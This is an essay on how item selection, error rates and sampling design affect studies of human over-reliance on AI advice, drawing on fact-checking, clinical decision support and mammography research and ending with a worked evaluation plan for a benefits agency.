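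The second result depends heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have reached by always following it. On photographs of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

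Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But the choice of items can produce the same pattern within a single task. In the fact-checking experiment, people did better than the AI on statements it rated as uncertain, and its advice did no harm. On statements it rated as likely true, the AI did better than people, and people with its advice did about 3 points worse than the AI alone. An experiment using only one of these groups of statements would have produced a different result with the same people and AI.

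The meta-analysis also gives more weight to experiments with more precise results, but it measures precision only by how much participants vary. The experiments used between 15 and 500 different items. A study that showed 15 images to a thousand people would count as very precise, even though a different set of 15 images might have reversed its result. Brunswik made the same complaint about studies with many participants and only one or two actors.

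In a reply titled *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. They checked all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants were told the right answers. The human-AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone in conditions with feedback (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly worse in conditions without it (by 0.17). The difference is uncertain, and no experiment in the collection tested feedback directly by giving it to some participants and not others.

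Newer research shows the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the meta-analysis, found that human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but worse than the better partner by 0.35. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found that the combination beat both partners in three of seven medical studies. In the other four, the AI was better than unaided doctors, and doctors using it corrected too few of its errors for the combination to beat it.

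Researchers chose which experiments to run, so the 106 experiments aren't a random sample of the ways people use AI, and their average doesn't show whether a typical workplace would gain or lose.

### The archive and the incoming cases

A random sample of the 41,969 statements supports conclusions about those statements, but not necessarily about the claims that fact-checkers at a social media company deal with. Those include rumours and political claims, many of which no Wikipedia page can settle. The share of true statements, 65.4%, reflects how people built and cleaned the database, not how often people encounter false claims.

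The radiology cases are closer to real work, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had first read the same X-rays. But the researchers included only patients without earlier X-rays, and left out children and poor-quality images. The results may therefore not apply to follow-up X-rays, where a radiologist can compare the new image with an earlier one. The participants also knew that the cases were old and that their answers would not affect any patient's treatment.

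Realistic cases are often hard to label. Hospitals tend to order a definitive test only when someone already suspects a disease, and for many chest conditions no such test exists. The researchers therefore used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. Other reasonable definitions changed the correct answer in up to 11% of cases, although the main results stayed the same. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only cases whose answer is certain, but then the sample no longer represents the hospital's patients.

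Wrong labels matter more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the fact-checking database, and attributed 12 of the disagreements to a wrong or ambiguous label. If that share is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to the measured 14%, though 20 statements are too few to be sure.

If researchers mislabel a right AI answer as wrong, a participant who accepts it counts as over-relying. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the AI is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, about 77 appear to be wrong, but about 28 of those are right. If participants accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, their measured over-reliance is almost 50% instead of 30%. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the same rate of label errors would raise it only to about 34%.

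### How many errors a random sample contains

Participants in the first fact-checking stage made 45,030 judgments, and the AI's more likely answer was wrong in about 12,000 of them. Few reliance experiments are this large, and many AIs are wrong less often. The typical experiment in the collection that Berger and colleagues re-examined had 30 trials per person. The next table therefore assumes that each participant judges 30 randomly drawn answers. The last column shows how many participants are needed to estimate the share of wrong answers that people accept, to within about 5 percentage points, if all judgments are independent.

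| AI accuracy | Average number of errors in 30 answers | Sets with no errors | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | almost none | 43 |
| 86% | 4.2 | 1% | 92 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% | 256 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | 1,280 |

Researchers can reach these numbers with crowd workers but not with most kinds of specialist. They need larger numbers to count only the trials where the person's initial answer was right, or to compare two interfaces.

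The table also assumes that each participant gets a new draw. If everyone sees the same 30 answers from an AI that is 95% accurate, there is a 55% chance that the set contains no errors or just one. With one error, the over-reliance rate would depend on how convincing that error was, however many people took part. Separate draws solve this problem for the group, but they provide little information about individuals. A participant who sees only one wrong answer can only have an over-reliance rate of 0% or 100%. An employer who wants to know which reviewers are good at catching errors would have to show each of them many more answers or deliberately include extra errors.

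## Evidence from real use, and mammography studied both ways

Studies of AI in everyday work show how people treat its advice when the consequences are real, but they often lack known correct answers and a record of what people answered before seeing the advice.

Some unusually detailed studies were done at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship instead of a medical degree. Since 2024 these clinicians' patient-record software has included AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to GPT-4o and returns advice.

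### Advice on request

At first, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice from the AI. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled visits in which clinicians had requested the fullest version of this advice. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits, comparing the notes from before the request, the AI's response and the final notes. This comparison is close to the two-step trial of a laboratory experiment.

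The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the responses (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly (58% in all). The first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the AI's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

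The two percentages count different things, so comparing them does not show that these clinicians would have done better to follow advice at random. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were matters of judgment and most were omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing after such a response was counted as having adopted harmful advice, whereas adopting beneficial advice, as counted here, always required a change. In 62% of the visits, clinicians made no changes in response to the AI, so a general reluctance to revise their notes could explain much of the gap. Experiments that define over-reliance by the final answer have the same weakness.

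The number of harmful responses also depends on who judges them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit of the same version of the tool, in which Penda's own quality team found no harmful responses among the 99 it scored. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by that team's standards, the chance of finding none in a sample of 99 would have been less than one in a thousand. The samples came from different months, but the physicians probably also applied a stricter standard. One physician contributed ten of the 37 most serious cases.

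Clinicians used the tool in only 47% of visits, and much more often at some clinics than at others. They may have asked mainly about difficult patients. The 58% therefore applies only to harmful advice that clinicians had requested, and they might treat unrequested advice differently.

### A check on every visit

Penda's second version removed the button. The AI reviews the notes at each stage of every visit and responds with a green tick, a yellow bell the clinician can open, or a red pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. In early 2025 Penda randomly gave this version to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the AI ran in the background without showing its alerts. Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda and OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o, compared 39,849 visits.

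They measured whether clinicians acted on the AI's advice using Penda's "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response to at least one part of the notes was red. Hiding the alerts from one group let them estimate what this rate would have been without the advice, which field studies can rarely do. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little. Penda then coached clinicians, told them how their own rates compared with their colleagues', and made the tool faster. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

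A lower rate means more agreement with the AI, which isn't necessarily better care. The researchers therefore asked physicians to look for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits, without telling them about the AI. The next table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error for each colour of the AI's last response.

| AI's last response | Error in treatment | Error in diagnosis | Error in choice of tests |
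|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 68.1% | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 54.0% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| Green | 33.6% | 20.5% | 30.7% |

The colours were a useful sign of errors in treatment and diagnosis but not in the choice of tests. Clinicians who cleared every red alert about tests would have improved their "left in red" rate without making fewer errors in choosing tests, at least as the physicians judged them. The bottom row matters most for over-reliance, because a third of the treatments with a green tick had an error and the tick may have reassured the clinician. The "left in red" rate omits these cases because it counts only the alerts that clinicians failed to clear.

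Clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. However, the physicians often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to shrink the difference between the groups, so it can't easily explain the improvement. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

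Patients' own reports could have settled this, but about 60% were missing. Among the patients Penda reached by phone eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with AI support were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that treated returning customers as evidence of good advice would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drug.

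A later randomised trial followed patients more closely. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit. As in the earlier study, the AI clearly improved the notes.

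They also asked an expert panel to review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected only 232 alerts outright, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions they had followed the AI to some extent. The panel apparently thought that they should usually have followed it further.

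These results point to under-reliance, but the choice of items nearly guaranteed that. Only 42 of the 1,000 alerts gave bad advice, too few to show much about over-reliance. Reviewing red alerts also excludes every visit in which the clinician made a mistake and the AI showed a green tick. To find out whether AI Consult makes clinicians complacent, the panel would also need to review a sample of visits with green ticks and compare them with visits where the AI gave a green tick but the clinician was in the group that never saw them.

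### What people don't submit and nobody checks

People's choice of what to bring to an AI can distort even a randomised study. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran one in which 57 experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. When METR (2026) surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

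Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks, of which 70 take an hour with or without AI and 30 take one hour with it and four without. AI reduces the total from 190 hours to 100, a saving of 47%. If the programmer submits only the first 70 tasks, the study will find no saving. METR estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning participants and 4% for new ones, but considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. It had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them less willing to work without AI.

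METR measured productivity, not reliance, so its results don't show whether programmers accepted wrong answers. But a reliance study that let people withhold tasks would also lose the tasks for which they depend on AI most, and researchers couldn't tell from the remaining tasks whether people check the AI's work more or less carefully on the missing ones.

Logs of chatbot conversations contain only the questions people chose to ask the AI. If someone has learned that a chatbot is bad at local history and looks up dates in a book instead, they are relying on it appropriately, but the log doesn't record that choice. Two groups of users could also accept different shares of the chatbot's wrong answers just because they ask about different things.

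A log also doesn't show what users do with an answer outside the conversation. One user may copy a wrong figure into a report, while another checks it in a different window and discards it. If neither writes anything more, the two conversations look the same. Follow-up questions such as "are you sure?" are easy to count, but users can check in other ways, and someone who asks may still accept a second wrong answer.

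Even when an organisation finds out about mistakes, it usually finds out about only some kinds. Suppose the AI at the travel site marks 500 genuine reviews as fake and 500 fake reviews as genuine, and the moderators accept 40% of each kind of error. They remove 200 genuine reviews and publish 200 fakes. If half the people whose reviews disappeared complain, the site learns of 100 mistakes, all of them wrongful removals. It might then tell moderators to be more sceptical when the AI calls a review fake, although they accepted just as many errors when it called a review genuine.

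### Mammograms with wrong advice

Breast cancer screening is a good task for comparing ways of selecting items, because researchers have studied it with deliberately wrong advice, with sets containing many cancers, and in ordinary clinics. It is also one of the few tasks where they can usually learn the right answer, either from a biopsy or by waiting to see whether a cancer appears.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Before deciding, the radiologists saw a suggested category, which the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

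According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops of 60 and 37 points are very large for professionals doing their normal kind of work. But like the drop in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, they combine the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice.

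The groups would also differ less in overall accuracy if wrong advice were rarer. With 30% of the advice wrong, the rates imply that inexperienced radiologists would be right 62% of the time and very experienced ones 71%. With 5% wrong, the figures would be 77% and 80%. A hospital could conclude from the first pair of figures that only its senior staff should use the AI, and from the second that experience makes little difference.

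An experiment published in July 2026 looked at missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the typical radiologist's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find. Radiologists also made fewer and shorter eye fixations on these images, which suggests that the AI affected how they searched as well as what they decided.

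### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

The share of cancers in a set can change radiologists' performance even without AI advice. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. The added cases had fictitious patient names, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where the share of cancers was 50%.

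Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. Radiologists also wrongly flagged a larger share of healthy women in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though this difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists may have lowered their threshold for reporting a suspicion, as people do in other searches when targets are common. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that work, the share of cancers changed how confident radiologists were but not how well they could separate cancers from normal cases overall. In the hospital study, though, the setting changed along with the share of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that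 no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues point out that a cleaner comparison is almost impossible, because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would need thousands of healthy cases.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, made a similar comparison in Sweden and added an AI. From a larger collection, they randomly drew 379 mammograms from women who had a breast cancer diagnosis within two years and 379 from women who stayed healthy. They already had the original screening radiologists' decisions. Three other radiologists, two of whom also wrote the study, read the set without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI's scores and marks. Two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged, as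 in ordinary Swedish screening.

The original radiologists had found 61% of these cancers. The study radiologists found 81% without AI and 75% with it. But the original radiologists had recalled only 2% of the healthy women for further tests, while the study radiologists would have recalled 33% without AI and 14% with it. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 women, seven of whom have cancer, close to the share in Swedish screening.

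| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 4.3 | 16 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 5.7 | 325 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 5.2 | 139 |

No screening programme could recall a third of the women it examines, so radiologists wouldn't read this way in a clinic. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the study radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and lowered their threshold for recall without realising it. That can't fully explain the result, because the study radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. Their *d′*, calculated here from how often they recalled women with and without cancer, was about 1.3, compared with 2.4 for the original radiologists, who also had earlier images and patient histories. The comparison also favours the original radiologists because some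 women were diagnosed only because those radiologists had recalled them.

The AI seems to have harmed detection in this experiment, since the study radiologists found 23 fewer cancers with it. After seeing its output, individual readers added only six new suspicions and withdrew 168 earlier ones, 111 about healthy women and 57 about women with cancer. They withdrew 30% to 48% of their weakest suspicions but almost none of their strongest.

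The choice of items may have determined whether the AI raised or lowered detection. At the threshold the researchers had set for ordinary screening, the AI flagged 69% of the cancers. Before discussion, the study radiologists flagged 84% on their own, and using the AI lowered this to 78%. The original radiologists had flagged only 64%. If radiologists' decisions move towards the AI's, the same AI would lower detection in the laboratory and raise it in the clinic.

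### Screening 100,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in the clinic by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

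A missed cancer usually stays hidden until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it, so the researchers waited to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer were not recalled.

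Sensitivity here means the cancers that screening found, divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. So the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. The rise in sensitivity counts all of them as successes, although finding some early may save lives and others might never have caused harm.

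### How both results can be true

The next table puts the mammography studies side by side.

| Study | Share of cancers | Wrong advice | Readers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | scored by BI-RADS category | 30%, made up by the researchers | 27 radiologists | right category | 80–82% with right advice, 20–46% with wrong |
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | about 1% | not tested | 14 radiologists | cancers missed; healthy women flagged | 30%; 20% |
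| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | not tested | 6 of the same 14 | same | 12%; 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | under 1% | no AI | screening radiologists, in pairs | cancers missed; healthy women recalled | 39%; 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | no AI | 3 radiologists, in pairs | same | 19%; 33% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, laboratory with AI | 50% | 17.5%, the AI's own errors | same 3 | same | 25%; 14% |
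| MASAI, ordinary screening | about 0.7% | no AI | 2 radiologists per mammogram | same | 26%; 1.5% |
| MASAI, with AI | about 0.8% | as it arose | 1 or 2 radiologists per mammogram | same | 20%; 1.5% |

The AI in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues missed 31% of the cancers and flagged 4% of the healthy women. It was wrong on 17.5% of the mammograms in their set, but would be wrong on only about 4% in a population where seven women in 1,000 have cancer. Wrong advice would therefore be rarer in screening overall, but not for the women who have cancer, because the AI would still miss 31% of their cancers. Whether it does more good than harm for them depends on what happens with the 69% it detects.

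Suppose that radiologists' detection rate for the cancers this AI misses falls by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment that AuntMinnie describes. Their overall sensitivity would then fall by about 10 points. The AI would make up for this loss if it raised detection of the cancers it flags by more than 14 points. Screening could therefore find more cancers with the AI than without it, even if the AI's misses badly misled radiologists. These numbers come from different studies and show only that the two results are compatible.

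The harm from an AI's own mistakes may also be smaller than the harm from made-up ones, because a real AI probably misses mostly faint or unusual cancers, many of which radiologists would also miss alone. Dratsch and colleagues also scored radiologists on the exact category, so a radiologist who called an obvious cancer merely suspicious would be counted as wrong, despite still sending the woman for more tests.

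How cases are chosen matters for healthy women too. In the clinic, the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases added to their work, while the original radiologists in the Swedish study recalled 2% of theirs. A radiologist had hand-picked Evans's American cases, while the Swedish cases were drawn at random. But the American figure is for one reader and the Swedish figure is for two readers and a discussion, and countries differ in how readily they recall women, so the gap can't be attributed to selection alone.

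The MASAI trial compared two whole screening systems, so its result doesn't contradict the laboratory experiments. The AI's score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. A low score on a mammogram with cancer could do harm both by reassuring the radiologist and by removing a second reader who might have disagreed. A high score added a second reader, whose help would count in the AI's favour even if neither radiologist paid attention to its marks. The difference in sensitivity combines all these effects.

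A health service considering the system tested in MASAI can learn more from that trial than from any of the laboratory studies. The trial provides little evidence that it would be safe for a hospital to have one radiologist read every mammogram with an AI's suggested category on the screen, because that is a different system. To find out how often radiologists in MASAI dismissed a cancer because of the AI, researchers would need to know what those radiologists thought before they saw its marks, or show some of them the same mammograms without the marks.

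## How to sample for an evaluation that speaks about deployment

The MASAI trial needed almost 106,000 women and two years of follow-up. Few organisations that use AI can run a trial like that, but many could take a random sample of the requests people actually made, grade the AI's answers, and show some of those answers to real users in an experiment. The experiment can estimate how the AI changes decisions at work, but not what happens to patients or customers afterwards.

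Suppose a national benefits agency gives its 3,000 caseworkers an AI assistant that answers questions about the rules, such as whether a student with a part-time job can claim help with rent. Caseworkers ask it 40,000 questions a month, and the agency wants to know whether it can trust them to use the assistant.

### The claim and the population

The agency should first write down the claim it wants to test, because different claims need different samples. Estimating what share of the assistant's wrong answers caseworkers accept requires a sample of those wrong answers. Measuring how much the assistant changes the share of questions caseworkers get right also requires a sample of the assistant's right answers, and caseworkers who answer the same questions without it. Testing whether a new layout helps caseworkers catch errors requires two randomly assigned groups, and the exact mix of items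 matters less.

Next, the agency has to define the population in terms of users, requests, AI answers and stakes. It might choose every rules question that caseworkers typed in May, along with the assistant's answers. Any boundary is partly arbitrary, like the cut-off for German cities, so the agency should state it and give a reason. For each question, it should also record the stakes, such as how much money depended on the answer and whether anyone could correct a mistake later.

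Evaluators have to decide whether to average over questions or over people. Suppose a tenth of an agency's caseworkers ask half the questions, and the assistant misleads them on 1% of their questions and everyone else on 5%. The assistant then misleads people on 3% of all questions, but the average caseworker's rate is 4.6%. Evaluators who want to describe the agency's errors need the first figure, which they can estimate by drawing questions at random. If they want to describe the average caseworker, they can estimate the second by drawing caseworkers at random and then the same number of questions from each.

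### Finding the cases

The agency can take questions from the assistant's logs, which contain everything caseworkers typed but not the questions they took to a colleague. If the agency is deciding whether to make everyone use the assistant, it needs those questions too. It could sample old case files and work out which questions the caseworker had to settle, whether or not they asked the assistant. It could also ask a random sample of caseworkers to keep a diary for a week, noting each question about the rules and where they looked for the answer. Diaries take a lot of work and people forget entries, but they can show what kinds of question the logs lack.

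Whatever the source, each case needs a known chance of selection. Drawing 2,000 of May's 40,000 questions at random gives each one a 1 in 20 chance. Taking the first 2,000 would be easier but would miss anything that comes up mainly at the end of the month.

Researchers will have to remove names and addresses. They should leave the rest unchanged, including spelling mistakes and irrelevant detail, since a tidied question may make a wrong answer easier to spot. If an answer came late in a conversation, participants need to see the earlier messages.

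### Grading the answers

Two specialists in the rules now work out the right answer to each of the 2,000 questions, preferably before they see the assistant's answer. They should not take part in the experiment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same recommendation in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas on medical images.

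The specialists also have to grade the difficult questions. If they skip every question that would take an hour to settle, the sample loses the cases on which the assistant and the caseworkers are most likely to go wrong. The FDA describes a similar problem, called verification bias, that occurs when researchers analyse only the patients whose diagnosis has been confirmed. Some questions will have no clear answer, and the agency should report how many there are instead of dropping them.

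At ten minutes a question, one specialist would need about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, to grade all 2,000 answers. The agency could reduce this with a quick check, perhaps by another AI, that flags suspicious answers. If it flagged 300, the specialists could grade all of those and a random fifth of the other 1,700, counting each sampled answer five times, for a total of 640 graded answers instead of 2,000. The sample would still represent errors that the quick check missed, though the estimate of how common they are would be less precise.

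If the specialists grade the full sample and find 100 wrong answers, the assistant's error rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

### Drawing extra errors and weighting them back

A random sample of 100 of these 2,000 questions would include only about five wrong answers. To learn more about errors, the researchers draw 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 50 of the 1,900 right ones. They then test caseworkers on these 100 questions with and without the assistant.

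| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the graded sample | 1,900 | 100 |
| Drawn for the experiment | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of being drawn | 1 in 38 | 1 in 2 |
| Weight | 38 | 2 |
| Change in caseworkers' accuracy with the assistant | +6 points | −12 points |

The weight is how many graded questions each drawn question stands for, which is one divided by its chance of being drawn. A plain average over the 100 items gives (6 − 12) / 2, or −3 points, so the assistant seems to do harm. The weighted average is:

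(50 × 38 × 6 − 50 × 2 × 12) / 2,000 = +5.1 points

The uncertainty about the error rate hardly affects this result. The figure would be 5.3 points if the assistant were wrong on 4% of questions instead of 5%, and 4.9 points if it were wrong on 6%.

Researchers can oversample cases where mistakes do more harm in the same way. Suppose ten of the 100 wrong answers concern whether to stop a family's payments. The researchers take all ten, with a weight of 1, and 40 of the other 90, with a weight of 2.25. If caseworkers lose 30 points on the payment cases and 10 on the others, the unweighted average loss is 14 points and the weighted average is 12.

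They also need cases where the assistant is right about stopping payments. If the graded sample contains 190 of those and the assistant raises caseworkers' accuracy on them by 6 percentage points, it prevents about 11 wrong decisions of this kind and causes three. A study that oversampled only the costly errors would detect the three wrong decisions the assistant causes but provide little evidence about the 11 it prevents.

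An equal split between right and wrong answers isn't always the best use of 100 items, because right answers make up 95% of the population and contribute nearly all the uncertainty about the net effect. Suppose the assistant's effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with unlimited participants, 50 right and 50 wrong answers give the net effect a margin of error of 5.3 points, so the +5.1 could be a chance result. A simple random sample of 100 questions would have a margin of about 4 points. Oversampling errors improves the estimate of the loss, and the agency can improve the estimate of the net effect by adding right answers. With 200 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the margin falls to 2.6 points, and the right answers have a weight of 9.5.

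### One wrong answer in twenty

Weighting corrects the proportions of items but not the behaviour of people who noticed those proportions. A caseworker who finds that half the assistant's answers are wrong will probably start to doubt all of them. Suppose this doubt halves the gain on right answers to 3 points and reduces the loss on wrong ones to 8. The correctly weighted result would then be 2.5 points instead of 5.1. FDA warns of this effect, which it calls context bias, when a set contains far more disease than readers normally see.

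The solution is to spread the errors across people. Each caseworker judges 20 questions, 19 with a right answer from the assistant and one with a wrong answer, placed at random. Four hundred caseworkers can cover all 250 items, with eight people seeing each wrong answer and 38 seeing each right one. Each caseworker sees errors at the assistant's normal rate, while the study as a whole tests 50 different errors. The plain average over all trials, (19 × 6 − 12) / 20 = 5.1, is therefore correct without weighting for the error rate. The researchers still need weights for anything else they oversampled, such as questions about stopping payments.

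This design also lets the researchers tell participants the truth about the assistant's accuracy. In some of the studies that Hullman and colleagues checked, participants received an accuracy figure that was wrong for the items they saw. Here, the researchers can tell caseworkers that the assistant is right about 95% of the time, which is true both at work and in the experiment.

Psychologists have a similar reason for spreading items across people. According to *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*, simulations suggest that researchers may need more than 100 stimuli (the pictures, sounds or other items that participants respond to) to detect smaller effects, and participants might get tired if they had to judge them all. Researchers can instead give each person a small share of the items, as long as they choose it at random.

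Including one error in 20 questions reproduces how often errors occur per question, but not per week. The average caseworker asks about 13 questions a month, and so sees a wrong answer roughly every six weeks. In the experiment, they see one within the hour and know they are being observed. The measured acceptance rate may therefore be too low, for the same reasons that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

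### The comparison without AI

To measure a gain or a loss, the researchers need to know how well caseworkers answer the same questions alone. A separate, much smaller group can provide this. Its members never see the assistant's answers, so there is less reason to limit how many of the questions the assistant got wrong each member receives. If each of 80 caseworkers answers 20 questions, including five that the assistant got wrong, the group provides 400 answers to such questions, as many as the 400 caseworkers with the assistant provide.

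Another option is the two-step trial, in which participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward. FDA points out that participants may put less effort into the first answer because they know help is coming, and that the second look gives them extra time, which could improve their answers even without AI. It suggests withholding help on some randomly chosen cases and telling participants only after they have given a first answer. Participants then have a reason to take every first answer seriously.

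A third option is for each person to answer half the questions with the AI and half without it, then swap the halves in a later session. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that people forget the cases.

### How many people, how many errors

Suppose caseworkers accept about 30% of wrong answers and the agency wants to know this rate to within 5 points. The standard formula for a percentage gives the number of independent trials with wrong advice:

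1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² ≈ 323

With one wrong answer per person, that is 323 caseworkers and 6,460 judgments. If the agency counts only trials in which the caseworker started out right, and 60% do, it needs about 540 caseworkers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new layout reduces acceptance from 30% to 20%, it needs about 290 in each group.

For trials to be independent, they must also cover many different errors. If 323 people all judge the same six wrong answers, the study has a sample of only six errors, however many people take part. Suppose acceptance varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that caseworkers accept some errors 10% of the time and others 50%. The average acceptance rate for six randomly chosen errors then has a standard error of 20 / √6, or about 8 points, and adding participants cannot reduce it. The next table gives the margin of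 error, which is about twice the standard error, for different numbers of errors and trials.

| Different wrong answers tested | 323 trials | 3,230 trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±17 points | ±16 points | ±16 points |
| 20 | ±10 | ±9 | ±9 |
| 50 | ±7 | ±6 | ±6 |
| 100 | ±6 | ±4 | ±4 |
| 323 | ±5 | ±3 | ±2 |

With 323 people, the agency gets its 5-point margin only if each person sees a different error. With only 50 different errors, the margin widens to 7 points. Increasing the number of errors from six to 20 narrows the margin far more than recruiting ten times as many people.

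Language researchers have known about this problem for decades, and Clark (1973) made it famous in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. If people read 20 particular nouns faster than 20 particular verbs, an analysis that treats only the readers as a sample supports a conclusion about those 40 words, not about nouns and verbs in general. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the point to a 1964 paper by Coleman and notes that it can also apply to faces, voices and logic problems.

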